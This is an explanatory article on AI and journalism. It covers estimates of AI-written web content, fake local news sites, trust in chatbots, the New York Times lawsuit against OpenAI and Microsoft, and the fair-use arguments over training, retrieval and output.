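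Better estimates are based on new pages. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite ran detection software on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl and classed about half of the recent ones as mainly AI-written, a share that had stopped rising. The software company Ahrefs examined 900,000 pages that were new in April 2025 and found that 74 per cent contained some AI-written text, but only 2.5 per cent were entirely AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, and Common Crawl misses many sites that block it, including newspapers. Sulzberger could fairly have said that most new web pages contain some AI-written text, which is a much weaker claim than that AI generated most of what is online.

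His claim that fake local news sites outnumber real ones matches a June 2024 count by NewsGuard. It found 1,265 sites that presented themselves as independent local news while hiding their political backing, including 167 linked to a Russian disinformation network. NewsGuard compared them only with the 1,213 daily newspapers that the Medill school had counted in the United States. That left out more than 4,700 weeklies, as well as local broadcasters and online-only newsrooms, so real local outlets easily outnumbered the fake ones. Many of the fake sites also predate ChatGPT, though AI has made such sites cheaper to run.

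Fake sites can do more harm if chatbots treat them as sources. In a 2026 test, NewsGuard asked Copilot in Mandarin how many Taiwanese people had signed a petition to impeach their president. Copilot repeated a false claim from AmigoNews.net, one of a network of 13 fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government.

### Disclaimers, use and trust

AI companies warn users not to rely too much on their products. Sulzberger quoted Microsoft's launch warning that Copilot was "for entertainment purposes only" and that people should use it at their own risk. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use told customers not to treat its output as a sole source of truth. When NPR published its results, Microsoft said its answers draw on search results and encouraged users to check the sources. These warnings are a weak safeguard for readers because few people check. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers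 are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

Sulzberger went too far in saying that AI companies don't correct errors. Apple suspended its AI summaries of news alerts in January 2025 after the BBC complained about false ones. He is right, though, that individual readers don't get corrections. A newspaper can attach a correction to an article, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each person, so a later accurate answer doesn't reach the people it has already misinformed.

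In 2025, 7 per cent of people in a 48-country survey by the Reuters Institute used AI assistants for news each week, as did 15 per cent of those under 25. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found that 9 per cent of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes. These figures don't include everyone who reads an AI summary in a search engine. Which?'s *Can you trust AI?* surveyed 4,189 British adults about information in general and found that more than half were using AI to search the web by September 2025.

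Some of these users trust AI more than the evidence warrants. The EBU cites BBC research in which just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. But as Sulzberger pointed out, when the Reuters Institute asked people where they would go to check something that might be false, a trusted news source came first and an AI chatbot last. People may accept a convenient summary from a chatbot without regarding it as an authority.

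Some of the trust in AI answers seems to come from the newspapers they cite. Reeves (2026), in *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, describes a survey in which the news brands behind an AI answer helped make it believable. But in the BBC research, 42 per cent of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

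## The Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in Manhattan on 27 December 2023, after negotiations with OpenAI failed. By early December 2026 the court had not decided the main question, whether the companies may train models on newspaper articles without permission.

The Times had written to OpenAI earlier in 2023 to complain about the use of its work. OpenAI's running account of the case on its website, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, describes good-faith discussions that ended "without warning" when OpenAI learned of the suit by reading the Times. In its complaint, the Times accused both companies of trying to "free-ride on The Times's massive investment in its journalism" by building competing products, according to O'Brien and Noveck (2026) in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes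 AI copyright fight*.

In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss several of the claims and said that the Times had manipulated prompts to produce the complaint's examples of copied articles. The two sides were still arguing over those examples in March 2026, when OpenAI asked for the prompts and for permission to question the Times's consultant, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

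### Consolidation and narrowing

Four other publishers brought similar suits in 2024 and 2025: Ziff Davis; the Daily News group, whose eight newspapers include the Chicago Tribune and the Denver Post; the investigative outlet The Intercept; and the Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes Mother Jones.

In April 2025 a panel of federal judges assigned Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan a dozen copyright suits against OpenAI, filed by book authors and publishers, so that one court could prepare them for trial together. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over evidence, and the parties can appeal her orders to Stein.

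Stein has narrowed the publishers' claims three times. In his first ruling, in April 2025, he rejected a claim that ChatGPT infringes copyright by summarising articles, because a summary that shares only facts and ideas with an article is not legally "substantially similar" to it. Under this ruling, a chatbot can tell people what a newspaper reported, and draw readers away from it, without the answer itself infringing copyright. The claims about the copying that makes such answers possible went ahead.

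In December 2025 Stein dismissed two of the six Ziff Davis claims that OpenAI had challenged, and part of a third. He also paused the parts of that suit about models outside the consolidated case, such as o1, so a ruling on the current motions will mainly address older models. According to OpenAI, he dismissed further claims by the Times and Ziff Davis on 6 August 2026.

### The order to hand over 20 million chats

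The publishers wanted the logs of users' conversations with ChatGPT to find out how often the chatbot had reproduced or drawn on their articles. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that this included chats users had deleted, but in June Stein refused to overturn the order, according to Law360. That October the parties agreed that OpenAI would no longer have to keep new chats.

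OpenAI and the publishers also disagreed about how many chats OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. The publishers say they asked for a sample of 120 million and accepted OpenAI's own proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then resisted handing over all 20 million. In a November letter to Wang, OpenAI (2025) pointed to its alternative of searching for conversations that matched the publishers' text and providing only those that might be relevant.

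Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, with identifying details removed. The company complied while it appealed. It also published a blog post titled "Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy" and argued that the order exposed the private conversations of people who had nothing to do with the case. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He reasoned that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, and that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of obtaining evidence.

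OpenAI's objection was reasonable, because people tell chatbots intimate things and a conversation can identify someone even without a name. But its alternative would have made the publishers depend on OpenAI's own search. They also couldn't have calculated how common copied passages were, since that requires the conversations without matches too. OpenAI's expert later used the full sample for that calculation, and his very low figure became some of the company's best evidence.

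### The sanctions motion

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding and destroying evidence. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026), 17 media organisations were behind the request.

The main accusation is that OpenAI misled the court about what it could search. In September 2024 its lawyers said the company had no tools to search its training data efficiently, so the publishers' experts had to do that work themselves. In May 2025 an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, declared that the company had no way to search a large set of chat logs for particular content and would have to build one.

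Wang later found that Monaco had been unprepared for his first deposition (questioning under oath) and ordered a second. According to the News Plaintiffs, he then admitted that OpenAI already had such tools. The company had been studying regurgitation since May 2022 in a programme called Project Giraffe. By June 2023 it had assembled 78 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, although it later told the court that preparing even 20 million would be slow and expensive.

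The publishers also say that OpenAI kept deleting logs after Wang ordered it to stop. They say the deletions included more than a million conversations chosen for the sample, and that OpenAI replaced these with others. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers' expert concluded that the replacements left the sample with too few conversations that used retrieval.

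OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri called the accusations "blatantly false" and said the Times was invading people's privacy as its case weakened. The company had earlier told the court that the 78 million conversations came from the same pool as the sample, and had told the publishers that they could have inspected them since April 2025. It had also said that Project Giraffe addressed a different question from the publishers'.

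The publishers want five sanctions:

1. OpenAI may not rely on the sample of 20 million chats.
2. The court finds that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" retrieval and regurgitation of the publishers' work.
3. OpenAI may not argue otherwise.
4. The judge tells the jury about these findings and that they are binding.
5. OpenAI pays the publishers' legal and expert costs of obtaining the evidence.

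The second would decide an important part of the case without a trial. Under the federal rules on lost electronic evidence, a judge who finds that the loss harmed the other side may order only what is needed to repair the harm. The judge may presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the company only if the judge finds that the company intended to deprive its opponents of it. The publishers also rely on OpenAI's alleged breach of court orders, for which a judge has wider powers.

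Wang's criticism of Monaco and of the first version of the sample supports some of the accusations. But much of Monaco's testimony is redacted in the public motion, so outsiders cannot tell how clearly he contradicted the company's earlier statements. Copied passages were also rare in the 88 million older logs, which weakens the request for a finding on regurgitation. The publishers have a better argument on retrieval, where the altered sample is almost the only evidence.

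OpenAI has in turn accused the Times of deleting evidence of Times employees' use of OpenAI's models. In November 2024 the publishers said OpenAI's engineers had erased their search results. OpenAI replied that a change requested by the Times had wiped a temporary drive and that the searches could be run again. In October 2026 the plaintiffs withdrew a study after OpenAI complained that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this.

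### The works and the five stages of copying

On 4 September 2026 the publishers, OpenAI and Microsoft all asked Stein for summary judgment. Of the more than 10.8 million works at issue, 6,030,928 are Times articles published between 1928 and 2024, two-thirds of them before 1981. OpenAI says there is no evidence that it trained on about 4.5 million of the 10.8 million works.

The publishers divide the alleged copying into five stages, according to PPC Land. The first four are acquisition, when a company collects articles into a dataset; training; grounding, the court papers' word for retrieval; and output, when a chatbot's answer repeats an article's wording. The fifth is hidden in the public version of the brief. Stein could therefore find that a company broke the law at one stage but not at another.

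### How the publishers chose which articles to put forward now

A judge can grant summary judgment only where the material facts are not in dispute, so the publishers have held back articles for which the evidence of copying is less complete. They include an article from the Times or the Daily News group only if it shares both 80 per cent of its three-word sequences and a run of 16 words with the defendants' copy. Before the texts are compared, software removes quotations, which are usually someone else's words, and all characters other than letters.

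Suppose an article consisted of this sentence: "The city council voted on Tuesday to close the old swimming pool on Mill Street after engineers found cracks in the roof and warned that repairs would cost more than two million dollars." It has 33 words and therefore 31 three-word sequences, the first two being "the city council" and "city council voted".

| Text in the dataset | Three-word sequences found | Longest shared run | Result |
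|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence with "shut" in place of "close" | 28 of 31 (90%) | 25 words | Passes |
| "Engineers found cracks in the roof, so the city council voted on Tuesday to close the old swimming pool on Mill Street." | 17 of 31 (55%) | 15 words | Fails both tests |

The second text fails the tests even though it takes all its facts and most of its wording from the article. The tests are strict enough that an article that passes them has almost certainly been copied, but one that fails may still have been copied in part, and a jury would have to decide.

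Ziff Davis uses a different method, which compares the words in two texts regardless of order. It counts a text as an exact match if at least 95 per cent of the words in one appear in the other. For revised versions of an article, 80 per cent is enough if the shared words also make up more than half of all the distinct words across both texts.

### The missing copyright notices

The publishers have a separate claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that in some circumstances forbids removing copyright information, such as an author's name or a copyright notice. To win, they must show that OpenAI intentionally removed such information when it extracted text from web pages, and had reasonable grounds to know that removing it would help or hide an infringement.

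OpenAI argues that if training is fair use, there was no infringement to help or hide. It also says that the purpose of its software was to find usable sentences, and that the loss of a byline was a side effect. Finally, it argues that the missing notices hid nothing from users, because its expert found that the source would have been obvious in 63 of the 68 alleged regurgitations in the chat logs.

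The second answer may be the hardest for the publishers. In *McGucken v. Shutterstock* (2026), the appeals court whose rulings bind Stein sided with a website that had stripped information from every uploaded image, mainly to avoid viruses and protect personal details. PayAuthors reports that the publishers say OpenAI designed its software to remove the notices. If they have documents that prove this, the Shutterstock decision will help OpenAI much less.

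Another judge in Manhattan dismissed a similar claim against OpenAI by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet in November 2024, because the sites had not shown that the missing information caused them concrete harm.

### What each side asks Stein to decide

| Party | Rulings it wants |
|---|---|
| The publishers | OpenAI and Microsoft are liable for copying and cannot rely on fair use; three elements of the copyright-notice claim are proved; statutory damages are due for each article, not each newspaper issue |
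| OpenAI | Training and Browse are fair use; publishers that had not yet blocked Browse gave it implied permission; the copyright-notice claim fails |
| Microsoft | It wins on every claim by the Times and the Daily News group |

Each side answered the other on 23 October. According to PayAuthors, the publishers argued that training and retrieval are not fair use, while OpenAI defended its training and disputed whether the publishers own and have properly registered millions of the articles.

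Even if the publishers won completely on these motions, a jury would still have to consider the articles below the matching thresholds, any remaining ownership disputes, the rest of the copyright-notice claim and the amount of damages. The retrieval and output claims against OpenAI, which await a decision on the sanctions motion, would also remain. If Stein instead finds that the facts relevant to fair use are in dispute, the jury may have to settle those first. A complete win for OpenAI would end most of the case against it, subject to appeal, though the publishers could still argue that particular ChatGPT answers copied their wording.

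The publishers want damages, and a court that finds infringement can also order a company to stop. In its original complaint, the Times also asked for the destruction of all GPT and other language models and training sets that incorporate its work. Under American law, a judge may order the destruction of infringing copies at the end of a case but does not have to. The September motion does not include this request, and it is unclear whether the Times would still pursue it if it won. A judge could more easily justify destroying the datasets, which plainly contain articles, than the models, because the parties disagree about whether the models contain copies at all.

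### The outside briefs and OpenAI's public case

On 6 November Stein allowed 56 amicus briefs, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The publishers' supporters include the News/Media Alliance, ProPublica and PEN America, as well as record companies, music publishers, the actors' union and the screenwriters' guilds. Sulzberger had called for this kind of alliance in Marseille. The documentary maker Ken Burns and the economist Joseph Stiglitz also joined briefs supporting the publishers.

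Technology trade groups, the investment firm Khosla Ventures and the AI companies Midjourney and Runway support OpenAI and Microsoft. So do the American Library Association and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The Justice Department had already filed a statement on 3 September backing their fair use defence. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither party. It thinks that training was probably fair use but that ChatGPT's copying from the web to answer questions probably is not.

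A week before Stein's order, OpenAI published extracts from 20 of the briefs that favour fair use. Rijo points out that the post mentioned no brief supporting the publishers. The post also quoted the law professor Matthew Sag, whom Hendrix lists as supporting neither party. A brief can favour fair use and still support neither party, since someone can think training is generally lawful without wanting OpenAI to win every claim.

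In the same post, OpenAI accused the Times of pursuing "an undeserved payday" at the expense of a principle that benefits everyone. The company says that the Times is financially healthier than ever, uses OpenAI's models itself and has resorted to aggressive tactics as its claims have shrunk. It contrasts the Times with the more than 20 publications that had become OpenAI partners by 2024. Kopit Levien has said openly that the Times wants to be paid. Whether the payment would be undeserved depends on whether OpenAI needed permission, not on the Times's profits or its use of OpenAI's models.

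In September, Axios expected Stein to decide in the coming months whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027 (*Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, 2026). Both companies had asked to argue their motions in person. By early December, Stein had apparently not ruled or set a hearing date, and the sanctions motion also seemed to be undecided.

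## Whether copying journalism for AI is theft or fair use

Sulzberger told publishers in Marseille that AI companies "violate settled law", but the judge in the Times's own case had not yet decided whether they violate it. Sulzberger also called the copying theft, which has a narrower meaning in American law than in his speech.

### Theft and infringement

The Supreme Court distinguished copyright infringement from theft in *Dowling v. United States* (1985). Paul Dowling had sold bootleg Elvis Presley records by mail, and prosecutors charged him with copyright infringement and with moving stolen goods across state lines. The court threw out the stolen-goods convictions by six votes to three, but his infringement convictions stood. The majority wrote that interference with copyright "does not easily equate with theft, conversion, or fraud". Unlike a car thief, a bootlegger leaves the owner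 with the copyright and still able to sell records.

That ruling interprets one criminal statute, and American lawyers still use the word "theft" for copyright infringement. Congress named a 1997 copyright law the No Electronic Theft Act. In 2005 Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that deliberate unlawful copying is "no less an unlawful taking of property than garden-variety theft". But he was writing about unlawful copying, and under the Copyright Act a fair use "is not an infringement". Anyone who calls AI training theft in the legal sense is assuming that it is not fair use, which is the question before Judge Stein.

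The word "theft" fits some of the AI industry's conduct better than the rest. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup of San Francisco considered more than seven million books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites. He wrote that buying a copy later "will not absolve it of liability for the theft". OpenAI got most of its newspaper articles from copies of web pages, some of them behind paywalls, which is harder to compare with piracy.

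As a moral claim, "theft" means that the companies took expensive work without asking and used it to build products that compete for the same readers. Sulzberger said the Times spent over $2 billion in 2025 to publish nearly half a million works. A person can reasonably object to the companies' use of that work even if a court finds it lawful. Sulzberger also quoted the novelist Margaret Atwood, who likened being copied by AI to being "murdered by my replica". Her complaint is about being replaced, though, and a writer whom AI replaces loses just as much if the developer trained it only on other people's books. Copyright law may not cover the loss from being replaced.

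### The defence that AI companies take only facts

Nobody owns facts, and on that point the law plainly favors the AI companies. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court let a publisher copy names and numbers from a rival's telephone directory because a person who finds a fact has not created it. If the first newspaper to report a flood owned that information, it could stop other newspapers from warning their readers.

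Copyright protects a writer's wording but not the facts it conveys. In 1979 *The Nation* magazine got hold of Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs and printed about 300 words of his own prose in an article on his pardon of Richard Nixon. *Time* then cancelled its deal to publish an extract. The Supreme Court ruled against *The Nation* in 1985, holding that the magazine could report what Ford had revealed, but that news value did not entitle it to copy his sentences.

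The best precedent for the AI companies is the Google Books case. Google had scanned more than 20 million library books, mostly without permission, so people could search them and see short snippets. In 2015 the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind Stein, decided this was fair use. The judges gave the example of a student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. A snippet from a biography gives the year, 1921, and the student no longer needs the book. The author may lose a sale, they said, but the student has taken only a fact, so copyright offers no remedy.

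A chatbot that reports when a hurricane will arrive seems to be doing much the same thing. This is a problem for publishers because not all the lost clicks researchers have measured are harm in the legal sense. If readers stay away because the chatbot gave them a fact in its own words, the loss may not count under copyright law.

Sulzberger replied that a chatbot can "spit out" facts only because the company copied entire articles. He is right about the copying, so the defence cannot succeed alone. A company that copies an article to get the facts in it still needs a legal excuse for copying the wording. Courts have sometimes excused such copying. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), an appeals court in California allowed a games company to copy Sega's code to learn how to make compatible games.

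In 2023, the News/Media Alliance made a stronger claim than Sulzberger's, telling the Copyright Office that models "retain the expressions of facts" without absorbing any underlying concepts, according to Fortune (2023). This overstates what models retain, because they can reproduce the wording of only a minority of articles.

In 1918 the Supreme Court gave fresh news some protection separate from copyright, ruling that one news agency could not sell another's reports from the war in Europe as its own while they were still new. Later courts left little of this "hot news" right, and in April 2025 Stein dismissed the publishers' hot news claim because federal copyright law displaces it.

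### The four factors

Fair use is the companies' main defence. Judges weigh four factors together, without fixed scores:

1. **Purpose.** Why did the defendant copy the work, and was the use commercial? Judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character.
2. **Nature of the work.** Fiction gets more protection than factual writing, and unpublished work more than published work.
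3. **Amount.** How much did the defendant take, compared with what the purpose required?
4. **Market effect.** Does the use harm the market for the work, or its value?

The defendant has to prove fair use, including the lack of market harm, though in the Second Circuit the copyright owner must first identify the market at risk. So the publishers are largely right that OpenAI cannot win on market harm merely by pointing to gaps in their evidence.

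In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court made the first factor harder for defendants. Andy Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph, and his foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. It looked quite different from the photograph, but the court said both pictures illustrated magazine stories about Prince. A defendant who uses a copy commercially, for much the same purpose as the original, needs some further justification.

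### How judges have ruled on AI training

In *Bartz*, Alsup found that training Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, on books was fair use and "exceedingly transformative", but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use. The authors who sued had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing text. They feared a flood of competing books, and Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival authors.

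Two days later, on 25 June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He rejected that comparison because a teacher does not enable one person to produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. Chhabria thought that companies would often break the law by training on copyrighted work without permission, because their models could flood the market. But he said the 13 authors who sued Meta "made the wrong arguments". They presented almost no evidence of this harm, and Meta's model could reproduce no more than 50 words of any of their books.

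OpenAI says the two decisions confirm that training is "highly transformative and protected by fair use". Both judges did find training highly transformative, but OpenAI leaves out Alsup's ruling on the pirated library and Chhabria's warning. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) points out that both decisions depended on the evidence in each case. Neither decision binds Stein, and neither involved newspapers or retrieval.

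On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit in Philadelphia became the first American appeals court to rule on copying for AI training. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that closed in 2021, had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from public court opinions. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each with a question and several graded answers. They based many questions on headnotes, short summaries of legal points that editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service, write above each opinion. The court upheld a ruling that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

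Ross argued that its users never saw a headnote, but the judges looked at the finished product. Westlaw used headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross copied them for the same purpose, which made its use "minimally transformative, at best", as Brinsa recounts in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026). Google Books could lead a reader to buy a book, whereas Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. Ross could also have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions, but it used the headnotes because that was quicker. The court said, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." It was not swayed by the small share of Westlaw's headnotes that Ross had taken, less than 0.1 per cent, because each headnote is a complete work.

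The opinion has clear limits. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's system wrote nothing of its own. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, had noted that the case also differed from the OpenAI case because headnotes are less creative than most writing and Ross competed with Westlaw more directly.

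Lawyers nevertheless expected the reasoning to come up almost immediately in other AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argued in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that companies like OpenAI had reason for concern. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The law professor Matthew Sag objected more broadly to the trial judge's 2025 decision, arguing in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) that the judge never explained how Ross differed from plagiarism detectors and digitised libraries, which other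 courts had allowed.

As of 5 November 2026, no appeals court had ruled on generative AI, and whether AI training is fair use was still an open question in the United States (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*).

### Training, retrieval and output

The factors can lead to different results depending on how an article is used. The table shows how they probably apply to the publishers' claims.

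| Factor | Training on articles | Fetching pages to answer a question | An answer that repeats an article's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Disputed; both California judges called training highly transformative | Favours publishers when the user wants the news | Favours publishers, except for short quotations |
| Nature of the work | Slightly favours AI companies | Slightly favours AI companies | Slightly favours AI companies |
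| Amount | Whole articles, but users rarely see the wording | A whole page or only a snippet | Depends on the length of the passage |
| Market effect | Disputed; turns on lost licence fees and dilution | Favours publishers if the answer replaces more than bare facts | Favours publishers, though such answers are rare |

The dispute over the purpose of training depends on how broadly a judge describes that purpose. OpenAI calls training "non-expressive" because the computer analyses articles for patterns and no person reads them. The publishers focus on the product and say that both they and OpenAI deliver news to readers. The Third Circuit's approach only partly helps the publishers, because Ross had one product with one use, while people use ChatGPT to write code, plan meals and study chemistry as well as to follow the news.

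The publishers also say that OpenAI lacked the justification *Warhol* requires. According to PayAuthors, they argue that the defendants' own experts admit the models did not need news articles to generalise. That argument resembles the Third Circuit's point about ease and necessity. OpenAI can answer that a model needs an enormous amount of text, though not any particular newspaper. If judges assess necessity separately for each publisher, every publisher can say that OpenAI could have left out its articles, and OpenAI would have no training set.

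The argument is also uncomfortable for Sulzberger, who told his audience that high-quality journalism is particularly valuable to AI companies. Both claims can be true if news improves a model without being essential to it, but the publishers' lawyers stress that news isn't essential, while Sulzberger, the publishers' most prominent speaker, stresses its value.

OpenAI has chosen good examples for the second fair use factor. The works in the suit include sports results from 13 July 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and Colorado snow totals, according to PPC Land. Copyright protects little in such lists but much more in an investigation or a long feature, so a judge could weigh this factor differently for different articles.

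On the amount, OpenAI notes that the publishers' experts extracted less than 4.4 per cent of each affected article, compared with the 16 per cent that the authors' experts got from Google Books. The comparison is fair within limits, and the publishers needed more elaborate methods. But Google designed its snippets to stop anyone piecing together a continuous passage, whereas a model that has memorised a passage can produce it in order. An average also hides the few articles that a model has memorised well.

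Lost licence fees may be the publishers' best argument about the market for training. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count them. Nobody owes a fee for a fair use, so treating the missing fee as harm assumes that the use was unfair. In 1994, however, the Second Circuit ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers already had a workable way to sell permission. Under that decision, lost fees count in markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. OpenAI's deals with publishers are evidence that such a market exists, though a deal to display current articles does not prove that there is one for training.

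OpenAI's comparison with Google Books is weaker for retrieval, because Google's snippets helped people find books, while a chatbot's answer saves its user from reading the page. A closer precedent may be the Second Circuit's 2018 ruling against TVEyes, which recorded television around the clock and let subscribers search the recordings and watch ten-minute clips. The court accepted that the service was useful and somewhat transformative, but ruled for Fox News because TVEyes was supplying Fox's programmes without paying for them.

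However, TVEyes showed the programmes themselves, while ChatGPT usually rewrites what it finds. The Roosevelt example favours OpenAI when an answer contains one fact, but TVEyes is the better comparison when the answer follows an article closely for several paragraphs. Similarly, the US Copyright Office wrote in a May 2025 report on AI training that retrieval was less likely to be transformative when a system summarises or abridges the articles it fetches than when it links to them.

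The Wikimedia Foundation's view is that training is probably fair use but reproducing fetched pages probably is not, which fits these precedents well. Wikimedia also has less obvious bias than most of the outside parties, since it lets anyone reuse Wikipedia's text under a free licence but depends on people visiting the site.

Before considering fair use, a court must decide whether a chatbot's answer copied protected expression. Stein has ruled that a summary of an article's facts does not. But in October 2025 he let novelists proceed with a claim about ChatGPT's detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones*, because a novelist invents the plot and characters that a summary repeats. In November 2025 another Manhattan judge, Colleen McMahon, refused to dismiss a claim by Condé Nast, The Atlantic and other publishers that the AI company Cohere's summaries of their articles were too close to the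 originals. Judges have not said how closely a news summary can paraphrase an article before it infringes.

Word-for-word copying is a simpler case. If a chatbot gives a user several paragraphs of a paywalled article, the output serves the same purpose as the article and replaces it. AI companies can argue that this hardly ever happens, which affects damages, or that the user caused it, but it is hard to see how they could call the copying transformative.

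### Market dilution

The publishers also rely on market dilution, the theory that AI output can harm a work's market by flooding it with cheap competing material, even when it copies nothing word for word. They take this theory from Chhabria's opinion in *Kadrey* and, according to PPC Land, quote him for the idea that news may be more vulnerable than other writing.

The case for the theory starts with the statute, which requires judges to consider the effect of the "use" on the work's potential market and does not require that the harm come from a copy. The Copyright Office agreed in its 2025 report, but called this "uncharted territory". The case against the theory is that copyright has always protected authors from copying, not from competition. A novelist who learned to write thrillers by reading John le Carré owes him nothing, even if le Carré loses readers as a result. According to Rijo,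 several of the outside briefs argue against the theory. The Third Circuit did not need the theory, because Ross was building a direct substitute for Westlaw.

To show how cheap a flood of AI articles could be, the publishers calculated from OpenAI's prices that generating a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800. The estimate is sound. The articles would contain 500 million words, or about 667 million tokens at the usual three-quarters of a word per token. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, so the output would cost $6,667. The remaining $133 would pay for a prompt of about 50 tokens per article at the model's input price of $2.50 per million.

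That is 0.68 cents an article. The Times's spending comes to more than $4,000 for each work it published in 2025, roughly 600,000 times as much. But a 50-token prompt contains hardly any information, so the news in the article would have to be made up or drawn from the model's training data. Adding 2,000 words of another newspaper's reporting to each prompt would roughly double the price, to less than one and a half cents. Such cheap rewriting is a realistic threat. The publishers cite Prism News, which they say runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees.

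The low price of AI-written articles does not prove market harm, because they harm publishers only if people read them. The publishers must also show that the flood of these articles resulted from copying their work. Fan and colleagues found that removing more than a thousand news publishers from the training data hardly changed small models' test scores. If a model trained without the Times could write the same cheap articles, copying the Times did not cause the harm. The publishers could answer that a fair test must exclude every unlicensed article from the training data, including copies on other sites, but nobody has run that test with a commercial model.

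### What people inside the companies have said

The Information's *AI Executives Fret About Existential Threat AI Poses—to Publishers* reports that, according to the publishers' court filings, AI executives worried their technology could wipe out publishers. Much of the internal commentary is blacked out in the public version of the September brief. In one passage that remains, PPC Land reports, Microsoft's lead counsel says the advantage of chatbots is that they answer a question instead of returning links to look through.

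Sulzberger quoted a leading Microsoft researcher, who wrote that one core promise of language models is that they can "substitute for the paid labor" of the people whose work trained them. He also quoted Microsoft's head of AI monetisation, who wrote that the open web's exchange of content for visitors "does not translate cleanly to an AI-first world".

Such remarks help the publishers, because the Third Circuit considered Ross executives' hope that their product would replace Westlaw. But remarks about what people expected are weaker evidence than a measured loss. Some executives may also have meant that chatbots would replace publishers by giving readers facts, which copyright permits.

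### Innovation, licensing and China

Sulzberger listed three other defences that rest more on policy than on doctrine.

One argument for fair use is that innovation needs copying without permission. The video recorder, the search engine and Google Books all relied on it. In 1984 the film studios came within one Supreme Court vote of making Sony liable for selling home video recorders, and they later earned fortunes from selling films on tape. A judge who stops a technology early may prevent benefits that nobody can yet foresee, including benefits to the people suing. Sulzberger replied that the AI companies can easily afford to pay for what they use. By his figures, private AI investment in the United States reached nearly $350 billion in 2025, and less than half of 1 per cent of that seemed to go to creators. Napster was also innovative, and it lost in court. The innovation argument is strong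 against a rule that would make training impossible, but much weaker against one that would only make it more expensive.

**Licensing is impractical.** Google's C4 collection drew on about 15 million websites. No company could negotiate with all their owners, many of whom it could not identify. Sulzberger's reply about the time and cost of data centres holds for large newspapers, many of which have signed deals with OpenAI, but not for an abandoned blog. According to Hendrix, an outside brief from the Human Consent Foundation and the talent agency CAA argues that training licences are workable. If licensing works for newspapers but not for most of the web, fair use might protect training on the blog but not on the Times. The four fair use factors allow that result, though a developer would then have to separate the two kinds of material before training.

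If American developers must pay for journalism and Chinese ones need not, the better models may come from China, and the news industry would have gained little. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that Ross made a version of this argument in March 2026, telling the Third Circuit that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security. Ross lost anyway. Sulzberger replies that weaker copyright would hurt America's creative industries, which is a fair point about the economy but does not answer the worry about falling behind in AI. A better answer is that China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require developers to respect intellectual property in training, although outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials enforce them. Congress could weigh national security directly, and is better placed to do so than a judge applying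 the four fair use factors.

### The government's positions

The US Copyright Office concluded in a May 2025 report that some AI training would be fair use and some would not. It thought companies went beyond the established limits of fair use when they copied vast amounts of work to produce competing material, especially if they had obtained the work illegally. President Trump dismissed the head of the office a day after it released the report.

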